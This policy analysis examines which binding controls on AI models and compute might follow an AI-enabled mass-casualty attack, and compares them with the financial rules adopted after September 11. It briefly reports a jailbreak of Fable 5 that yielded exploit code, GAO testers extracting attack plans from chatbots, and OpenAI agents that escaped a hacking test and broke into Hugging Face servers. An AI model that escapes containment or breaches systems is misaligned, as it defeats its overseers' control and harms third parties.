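# Binding controls on AI models and compute that an AI-enabled attack could bring about

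## The four proposed controls and the kind of attack in question

An AI-enabled attack is one in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system materially helped the attackers with planning, acquisition, production or execution. If such an attack killed a large number of people, governments would come under pressure to impose legal duties on companies that build AI systems, on companies that rent out the computing power those systems need, and on one another. Four proposals come up most often: identity checks on customers who rent computing power, compulsory safeguards on AI models that companies run for the public, limits on publishing models for anyone to download, and an extension of United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 to cover AI. The resolution, which the Council adopted in 2004, obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, meaning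 any person or group not acting under the lawful authority of a state.

Whether an attack counts as AI-enabled depends heavily on what "material" means. If an attacker used a chatbot only to translate a manifesto, hardly anybody would call the attack AI-enabled. An attacker who learned from the chatbot which target to choose and what to buy has had material help. Many actual cases fall between these two, and prosecutors, victims' lawyers and AI companies will disagree about which ones count.

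### The steps of an attack

In most attacks, somebody forms the intent, gathers information and makes a plan, acquires materials or access, produces a working weapon, and delivers it to the target. AI could help at each step, though more at some than at others.

A chatbot may strengthen a person's intent to attack. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He and a chatbot "girlfriend" had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes the case but doubts that software turns people into terrorists, because radicalisation depends on people and circumstances that nobody has shown how to automate.

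AI use is clearest in planning. Small Wars Journal (2025) drew on a database of that year's plots and attacks, in which people used AI to learn things such as how to avoid detection, to visualize the attack in advance, and to refine their tactics in conversation.

At the acquisition step, a chatbot can suggest what to look for but can't go to a store and buy it, Kevin Walsh says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Walsh directs technology audits at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office. In spring 2026, GAO investigators posing as ordinary users got attack plans from four leading chatbots in under twelve hours. Walsh thinks AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, could help more with acquisition as they become able to book and buy things. In production, AI can help find the fault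 when a first attempt fails. In delivery, it can help with timing and routes, and in a cyberattack it can carry out the delivery itself.

How much this matters depends on where would-be attackers usually get stuck. Someone who plans to drive a car into a crowd needs little information and doesn't have to make anything, whereas a biological attack requires a lot of information and production work. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway, because the attacker would still have to obtain the materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Al-Qa'ida put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but, according to the West Point article, has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability.

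The article concludes that AI has so far made terrorists more efficient without giving them new abilities. That seems a fair reading of the evidence it cites, but efficiency alone can matter a good deal. If planning an attack takes an afternoon instead of months, more people may attempt one, even if each of them is no better at it.

### Whether such an attack has already happened

As far as news coverage up to December 2026 shows, no court or official inquiry has found that AI help was decisive in an attack that killed many people. However, people who went on to kill have used chatbots while preparing, and there are fairly detailed records of two such cases.

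On 10 February 2026 a teenager killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, first at home and then at a secondary school. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) draws on the attacker's chat history and describes repeated conversations with ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, about building and using firearms between June 2025 and the month of the shooting. The use of AI is therefore well documented, and some of it was practical, but nobody has settled whether fewer people would have died without it. The courts may have to try to decide that question, since Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over the company's alleged role.

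The other case is the car bomb that killed eleven people, by the investigators' count, near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025. India's National Investigation Agency alleges that one of the accused used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosive devices, which he then helped to develop and test, according to Outlook India's *Red Fort Blast Probe*. *Red Fort blast* (Singh, 2026) reports that a special court had accepted the 7,500-page chargesheet by the end of August 2026, so the allegations had not yet been tested at trial. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT contributed alongside YouTube and what the agency describes as a good deal of trial and error.

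Wider counts vary with what they include. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths, which does not mean that AI caused them. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026) repeated the London non-profit's figures in November in a report on a British public hearing. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), analyses twelve violent plots in Europe and North America that AI chatbots supported. MEMRI, a media monitoring institute, counts more broadly. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reports that MEMRI lists the Bourbon Street attack in New Orleans, which killed 14 people,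 among incidents involving AI.

Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. One former member told her that the group used AI "a lot", including for questions about bombs, according to an account quoted in ADF Magazine. If such accounts are right, AI has probably already contributed to killings that would not appear in any tally of public cases.

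The two best-documented cases involved guns and home-made explosives. Nobody has made public a case of the kind that worries biosecurity researchers most, in which a model helped someone engineer a disease that then killed people. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO test, says in Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* that without action by Congress a major AI-planned attack is a question of "when – not if". The GAO result makes her warning harder to dismiss, though she is arguing for legislation.

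### Models, weights and computing power

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model without the developer knowing.

A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights and offers access only through a service it can monitor. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on closed models. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a closed model to a helper whose dealings with you are controlled by the company, and an open one to a helper you can take home and use as you like. Guerra's team at RAND found that stripping the safeguards from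 open-weight models was cheap and easy. The same freedom also has lawful uses. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the company turned to open-weight models for its investigation because the guardrails on closed ones misclassified the work as an attack.

Compute is the processing power that trains or runs a model. A user can own it or rent it from a cloud company. Someone who needs a large amount for a short time has little reason to buy it, and the cloud company can ask for identification before renting it out.

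Misuse safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping people cause harm: training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and restricting access.

Uplift is how much using AI, rather than other available sources, increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Tech Against Terrorism counts a chatbot's answer as uplift only if it goes beyond what a web search easily finds. An answer can meet this test and still fail in practice. Homeland Security Newswire mentions a 2025 laboratory study in which chatbots frequently gave novices incorrect advice.

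### The four measures

Customer checks would require cloud companies to verify who rents their computing power, assess the risk each customer poses and keep records, as know-your-customer (KYC) rules require of banks. The checks would apply at the planning step of an attack. An attacker who wants to run or retrain a powerful model without its developer's knowledge may need more compute than they own, and a check would either deter them or give the police a record of their name. The checks would not stop an attacker from using a model small enough to run on their own machine.

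Mandatory safeguards would apply to companies that run closed models as a service. The law would set a standard for refusals, filters and monitoring, and might add a duty to report dangerous users. Some current laws already require part of this. This measure too is meant to block planning, but it could also hinder production to some extent, since a filter can catch requests for help fixing a weapon that doesn't work. Through monitoring, Anthropic found, banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News notes that it could do so partly because its models are closed.

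A limit on releasing weights would bind developers before they publish. A law could forbid the release of models above some level of capability, or require safety tests or a licence first. This control also targets planning, but by attackers who run the model on their own computers, where no company can watch them. Timing matters more here than for the other measures, because a cloud company can drop a customer and a developer can tighten a filter, but nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating. Tech Against Terrorism is alarmed by altered open models but opposes a ban, and would rather intervene where people evaluate and distribute them. A rule along those lines would bind model-sharing sites as well as developers.

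Extending Resolution 1540 would bind states, and each state would then write the rules for its own companies. The resolution already requires every state to have and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for them, away from non-state actors, so it now applies mostly to acquisition and production. An extension would add AI models or services that could help someone build such weapons. The resolution doesn't cover guns or ordinary explosives, so neither Tumbler Ridge nor the Red Fort bombing would have come under it.

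The first three measures all act mainly on information. Controlling information is only one of four layers in the strategy Guerra describes against a pandemic-scale attack. The others are keeping materials out of the wrong hands (for instance through gene synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA or RNA check their customers and orders), detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack and tracing its source fast enough to deter the next one.

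### Binding and voluntary, national and international

A control is binding if it is a legal duty with penalties for breaking it, unlike a company's voluntary pledge. In June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI shut down an account belonging to the attacker over talk of gun violence. Some worried employees urged the company to alert the authorities, but it decided not to. OpenAI was free to make that choice, whereas a binding duty to report would have required it to alert them and penalized it if it didn't.

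National law mostly reaches only companies that do business in the country. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, publishes the weights of its powerful Kimi models. An American limit on releasing weights would not stop Moonshot from publishing the next one, and an attacker in Ohio could still download it. International rules are meant to cover such cases. A treaty binds the states that join it. A Security Council resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter binds every member state, including those that had no say in it, but any of the five permanent members can veto it. Either kind of rule applies to companies only once a national parliament or ministry has turned it into domestic law.

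### Three tests

Each of the four measures has to be judged on whether governments would adopt it, whether anybody could enforce it, and whether it would have stopped the attack.

Whether a control is adopted depends on who has to agree to it and who can block it. CBS News reported that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. A government that wanted such a prohibition after an attack would start with those companies opposed to it.

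Enforcement depends on whether an authority can notice a breach and reach whoever committed it. Both are easier with a cloud company, which has offices, auditors and a bank account, than with someone who keeps a file on a private computer, because officials may never learn that the file exists.

The last question is the hardest because it concerns something that did not happen, and the answer has to account for what the attacker would have done instead. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's safeguard worked as designed and the company closed the attacker's account, but the attacker had a second one, which the company says it found only after the police had identified the shooter. A law that only required companies to close dangerous accounts would therefore have made no difference. A duty to check identities or to tell the police might have, though nobody can say what the police would have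 done with a report eight months before the attack. The answer also depends on the kind of attacker. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop someone acting alone but would not slow a sophisticated state with a bioweapons programme. Boko Haram, which according to Juelich has specialised units and internal training for its use of AI, is somewhere between the two.

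## How an attack could lead to a binding rule

For an attack to produce a legal duty for AI companies, investigators would normally have to establish that AI helped, officials would have to settle on a technology to blame, someone would need to have a proposal already drafted, and the government would have to find a legal power to impose it. These steps need not come in that order, and a proposal can stall at any of them. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two AI models within hours, on evidence that their developer disputed. A bill that members of Congress introduced the following month, after a real break-in, was still in committee in late November.

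### Proving that AI helped

If the attacker used a closed model, investigators can get dated records of the attacker's conversations from the model's developer, with a warrant if necessary. However, the developer can hand over only what it has kept. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began to require 30-day retention of customer data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this change "carries real costs for us with customers". The Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations about guns began eight months before the shooting, so a 30-day log would have held only the last of them. An attacker's own saved chats may go back further, if nobody has deleted them.

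With an open-weight model, the only record of its use may be on the attacker's computer, and the attacker can wipe or encrypt it. Investigators might find the model file without any conversations, a bill for rented computing power, or nothing.

This probably skews the public record. Using a closed model leaves evidence with a third party, so closed models will tend to appear more often in court papers and news reports, even if attackers use open-weight models just as much. The first mass killing that investigators can firmly trace to AI help is therefore likely to involve a company that kept logs, and the pressure for new rules would fall on that company first.

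Even with a full log, it may be unclear whether the chatbot's answers made a difference to the attack. A criminal court may never need to decide this, since a bomber is guilty with or without a chatbot's help, and there is no trial if the bomber dies. The question would come up in a public inquiry or in lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge, but either can take years, so a government that wanted to act within weeks would have to do so before the question was answered.

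Two bombings in 2025 passed the first stage quickly but went no further. On 1 January an American soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as explosives inside it went off, injuring seven people. Within a week the police announced that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. On 17 May a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four others. In early June federal investigators said that he had used an AI chat program for his research.

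Neither case led to a federal law on AI models. More than a year after the second bombing, Congress had still not agreed on a federal framework for AI, leaving it to state laws and general statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). One likely reason is that the bombings had few victims. Another is that prosecutors could already bring charges under existing law, as they did in the Palm Springs case against a second man accused of supplying the bomber with chemicals. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had given the Las Vegas bomber only information that was already public, which made it harder to argue that a rule on chatbots would have stopped him.

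### How the facts would favour one control over another

If the attacker used a closed model, attention would turn to the developer, which could have refused the requests or reported the user. That would favour mandatory safeguards or a duty to report dangerous users. An attack using an open-weight model would favour limits on release, though these would come too late for the model already used. Italy banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but anyone could still download the weights, as CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) points out. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, proposes legal duties for the sites that distribute such files. If the attacker had rented the computing power, the obvious demand would be that providers check their customers.

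The attacker's nationality affects the legal options as well as the politics. Export controls govern what foreign people and countries may receive, so they are poorly suited to an attack by an American using an American model at home. Export controls and an appeal to the United Nations would both seem much more fitting after an attack by foreigners. If the model itself is foreign, a government can restrict its domestic use. One bill before Congress would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Such a rule might protect the government from a compromised model, but it would not restrict a terrorist using one on a personal laptop.

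The kind of rule would also depend on the means of attack. Resolution 1540 covers biological weapons, so after a biological attack diplomats could present new duties on AI as an update to rules that every state already has. They could not do this after a cyberattack, which would more likely lead to restrictions on who may use the models best at finding software flaws.

Many cases will be less clear-cut. An attacker may have used two chatbots, an open-weight model and a search engine, and officials could then emphasize whichever tool supported the control they already wanted.

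### The legal routes compared

Once a government has chosen a control, it needs a way to impose it. The quick routes rely on existing powers, which legislators usually wrote for other purposes.

| Route | Likely time to take effect | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under existing powers | Hours to weeks | Companies that an existing statute already reaches | A court may find that the statute doesn't stretch that far, and the government can drop the order at will |
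| Interim rule | Days or weeks once officials have a draft | Every company in a defined class | It needs the same statutory footing as an order, and objections arrive after it is in force |
| Statute | Usually many months, sometimes weeks after a shock | Everyone within the country's jurisdiction, with new penalties if legislators want them | Either chamber or the president can stop it |
| Security Council resolution under Chapter VII | Days or weeks if no permanent member objects | All UN member states | One veto ends it, and states must still pass their own laws |
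| Treaty | Years | States that join | The states that matter most may stay out |

A US executive order is quick to sign but gives the president no new power over companies. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI asked agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine new models for up to 30 days. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. To make such reviews compulsory, the president would need authority under an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress.

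An interim rule takes effect before the public has commented on it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department issued one on 16 November 2026 to address a loophole through which Chinese AI developers had rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. Eighteen days earlier, the New York Times had reported that US intelligence suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of being a Chinese asset. Commerce may well have been working on the rule before the Times report. If so, the case fits the third stage, in which officials can move fast when they already have a draft.

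The Security Council can act as fast as a national ministry. It adopted Resolution 1373, on terrorist financing, 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Treaties take far longer. States negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before opening it for signature in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997.

### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

The best test so far of the fastest route involved no attack. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They used it to get the model to identify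 several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, considers this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced.

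The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. A company that had already verified its customers could have kept serving the Americans among them, so identity checks might narrow the effect of an emergency order as well as help identify attackers.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code. One of these was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which a letter to Anthropic could not restrict. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had reason to play the problem down, but Commerce did not publish the evidence others would need to judge. In a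 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the department's technical evaluations. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first.

### Whether Commerce had the power

Commerce used an "is informed" letter. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses these letters to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for something. They take effect at once, without public notice or comment. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, but this one was unprecedented in breadth, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

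Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China. It fits the order badly, because the order covered foreign nationals from all countries and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence use he had in mind. The second is a clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

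Both provisions raise the question of whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the weights. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can "distil" a model by training another one on a huge number of its answers. The Harvard essay disputes this. With effort, people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner as a deemed export.

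The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Export law covers information necessary to develop controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as those that help someone build tools for a cyberattack. That would justify controlling the dangerous answers. To ban all foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was the fact in dispute. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law already covered it.

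A better-fitting rule existed briefly. The Biden administration put model weights on the export-control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Even that rule would have targeted transfers of the weights, which users of a closed model never receive. According to the Harvard essay, the president's emergency economic powers seem no better suited, since Congress has barred their use against "informational materials".

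A biological attack would probably give Commerce a stronger legal basis for such letters. Just Security explains that the 2018 act lets the department send them about activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, and a model that had helped someone make a pathogen would fit that description much better than Fable 5 did. Published weights would be harder to restrict, because the export regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and an open-weight model is an obvious candidate for the exemption.

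### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, and public access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, put staff and computing power into joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the industry.

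A binding control had turned into a set of promises in under three weeks, but the threat of a binding control remains. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

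Critics wanted a regular procedure. Martijn Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States uses blunt measures because it has no trusted process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Users in other countries also lost access, and CEPS complains that Europe had no say.

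The episode makes it fairly likely that, after a real attack, a US administration could switch off an American closed model by order the same evening. It is much less clear whether the order would survive a serious court challenge.

### The kill switch bill after the Hugging Face breach

A few weeks later, a breach gave two members of Congress an occasion to introduce a bill they had already drafted. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had announced the breach.

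Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year to be covered.

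The bill probably would not have covered the breach that made it famous, because it counts only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to third parties. OpenAI's agents were in a test, and one of the models behind them was unreleased. This risk is common with proposals written before an event, since their drafters had other dangers in mind.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a similar bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 14 September, Trump had called the claim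 that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend the development of a dangerous model, had not passed either. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have enacted any law in response to the breach.

Prospects for legislation may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and Lieu joins the House leadership. Trump could still veto what they pass, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

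Controls on AI chips for China moved faster that autumn. Three bills had been in preparation for months when the Megaspeed affair damaged Nvidia, the chip company with most to lose from them. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to attach all three to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Nvidia had led the lobbying that kept a similar measure out of the previous year's defence bill. An event that discredits the main opponents of AI bills in a month when Congress has a bill it must pass might help those bills as much as an event that proves the danger.

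All of this is weak evidence about what would follow a mass-casualty attack. Only the two bombers of 2025 died in these events, and no terrorist was behind the Hugging Face breach. Paul's objection and Trump's scorn came when the danger was still largely hypothetical, and both men might change their positions after hundreds of deaths. Both 2026 cases also involved American companies that admitted the facts and cooperated with the authorities. If the attackers had run an open-weight model privately, the government might not know for months which model they had used, and there might be no company it could order to switch the model off.

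## Rules against terrorist financing after September 11

The proposal to have cloud companies check their customers is copied from duties that banks already have. Governments wrote or extended many of those duties in the seven weeks after 11 September 2001, so banking is a well-documented case of an attack producing binding rules for an industry that the attackers had used. The rules have since spread to nearly every country, but it is unclear how much terrorism they have prevented.

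### What governments already had

Governments could act quickly after September 11 because most of the laws and institutions they needed already existed. Since 1970, the Bank Secrecy Act has required American banks to help fight crime by keeping records and reporting large cash transactions. In the 1980s, during the war on drugs, Congress made money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime so that they look legitimate) a crime in its own right. Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, explains that American officials thought acting alone would put their own banks at a disadvantage and leave launderers free to use other countries. In 1989 the United States and its G7 partners therefore set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes standards against money laundering. It published its first forty recommendations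 in 1990.

Terrorist financing got less attention. In December 1999 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention, proposed by France, that requires its parties to make such financing a crime, but the convention did not enter into force until April 2002.

American officials had also drafted stricter rules for banks but failed to get them adopted. In 1999 the Treasury and the bank regulators proposed a "know your customer" regulation that would have required banks to find out who really owned the money in an account and where it came from. The Treasury received more than 200,000 negative comments and dropped the idea, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph* (Roth, Greenburg and Wille, 2004). The next year, a bill on foreign banks' American accounts failed in a Senate committee. Congress had told the Treasury in 1994 to regulate money-transfer shops, but the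 Treasury was still postponing the rules in the summer of 2001.

### Seven weeks in 2001

President George W. Bush signed an order on 23 September that froze the assets of al-Qa'ida and its supporters. The order bound only Americans and transactions under US jurisdiction, so the United States sought a wider measure at the United Nations. Five days after the order, the Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1373* (2001), which invokes Chapter VII of the UN Charter and requires all states to suppress terrorist financing, make it a crime and freeze terrorists' funds. The resolution imposed on every state a central duty of the 1999 convention, which hardly any had joined. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), the Council also set up a committee to monitor compliance and gave governments 90 days to report.

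On 26 October Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act. Title III, its financial part, revived rules that Congress and the banks had largely rejected before the attacks, and the commission's staff thought that many of them were only loosely connected to terrorist financing. Section 326 required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts. It was less demanding than the 1999 proposal because banks did not have to find out where a customer's money came from. Banks did not have to identify the people behind most company accounts until 2018.

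FATF followed on 31 October with eight special recommendations on terrorist financing. It asked governments, among other things, to license informal money-transfer businesses and regulate non-profit organisations.

*The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism* (Zagaris, 2004) traces how rules against money laundering and rules against terrorist financing became one system. The rules merged quickly, although the two crimes are different. A launderer starts with dirty money and tries to make it look clean. Someone who finances a terrorist may start with a salary or a charitable donation, and the only criminal thing about the money is its purpose. A bank that watches for large sums of doubtful origin will therefore miss most people who finance terrorists, even if it catches some launderers.

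### One customer's path through the system

When a nurse in Minneapolis opens an account to send money to her parents in Somalia, the bank must first identify her. The rules that carry out section 326 require it to take her name, date of birth, address and an identification number, check them (usually against a passport or driving licence), and keep the identifying details for five years after she closes the account. Some countries had gaps in such identity checks before 2001. Most of the money for the September 11 plot passed through the United Arab Emirates, where one of the plotters' helpers sent six wire transfers. For five of them he used an alias or a partial name and showed no identification.

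The bank then gives the nurse a risk rating based on her job and the account's purpose. Her job would lower the rating and Somalia would raise it, because the country at the other end of a payment is one of the main things banks look at. The bank also checks her name and her parents' names against the government's sanctions lists. If one of them is on a list, the bank has to block the money and report it. A shared name can cause a false match, which an employee has to sort out.

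Once the account is open, software monitors it for unusual payments. If the nurse normally sends $300 a month but one day receives $20,000 from strangers and forwards it within hours, the software alerts an employee. If the employee finds no innocent explanation, they file a suspicious activity report, which the bank is not allowed to tell the nurse about. In the United States, the report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. FATF expects every country to have such a unit, which collects reports from many banks, looks for connections and passes leads to investigators.

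The government thus leaves most of the judgement to the bank and punishes it for letting illicit money through, but not for turning away honest customers. Morse says that fines for such failures came to nearly $2 billion in 2021, and that Standard Chartered once paid $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches.

These checks probably would not have stopped the hijackers. They received wire transfers, brought in cash and traveller's cheques, and spent the money on flight lessons, rent, food and cars. To a bank they would have looked like foreign students with money from home. In the staff's view, the laundering controls of the time did not fail, since they were not designed to catch such transactions. The newer controls may not be much better at catching them. After the attacks, banks tried to build a financial profile of a terrorist and gave up, and Roth and colleagues concluded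 that banks know how to detect laundering but not terrorist financing.

### How FATF gets states to comply

FATF has about 40 members and is not based on a treaty, and its recommendations are not legally binding. Even so, FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in its network, most of which belong through regional bodies that have promised to follow standards they did not write.

Officials from other governments evaluate each country in turn. They rate its laws against every standard and judge how well the laws work in practice. FATF (2025) says its latest round of evaluations, which began with Belgium and Malaysia, puts more weight on results. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve, and FATF publicly names it if it doesn't improve enough.

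FATF's *grey list* (2026) contains countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses by a set date. Its blacklist contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. It requires no penalty for grey-listed countries, and it says banks need not apply extra checks to every customer connected to one.

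The lists nevertheless seem to have changed many laws. More than 100 countries passed laws on terrorist financing or money laundering in the weeks after the attacks, but many of these laws had large gaps. By Morse's count, only about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009. FATF began its present form of listing in February 2010, and by about 2015 the number was over 100. Morse found that after 60 months nearly all the listed countries had adopted such laws, compared with roughly a quarter of the others, and she estimates that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt them. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, took longer than some countries that were.

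In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that banks enforce the rules. She found that international banks moved resources away from blacklisted countries. Payments to and from a blacklisted country become slower and more expensive, so its own banks lose business and press their government for stricter regulation, which banks rarely do. Countries that depended most on cross-border banking complied fastest.

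Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, report results that cast doubt on whether markets, including banks, enforce the lists. Morse's main model of bank lending showed a fall of about 14% after listing, but it covered only ten countries because of gaps in the economic statistics. With all 47 listed countries included, and without the economic controls, the fall shrinks to about 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Records of international payments show that newly grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments but sent as many as before. Banks can also buy risk profiles of individual clients from specialist firms, which give them better information than a list of countries.

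Even if the critics are right, governments may have passed the laws because they expected to lose money. In that case, Morse's finding on legislation would still hold, and only her explanation for it would need to change. FATF also told listed countries exactly what to fix, so some of them may have responded to the instruction and the embarrassment more than to pressure from banks.

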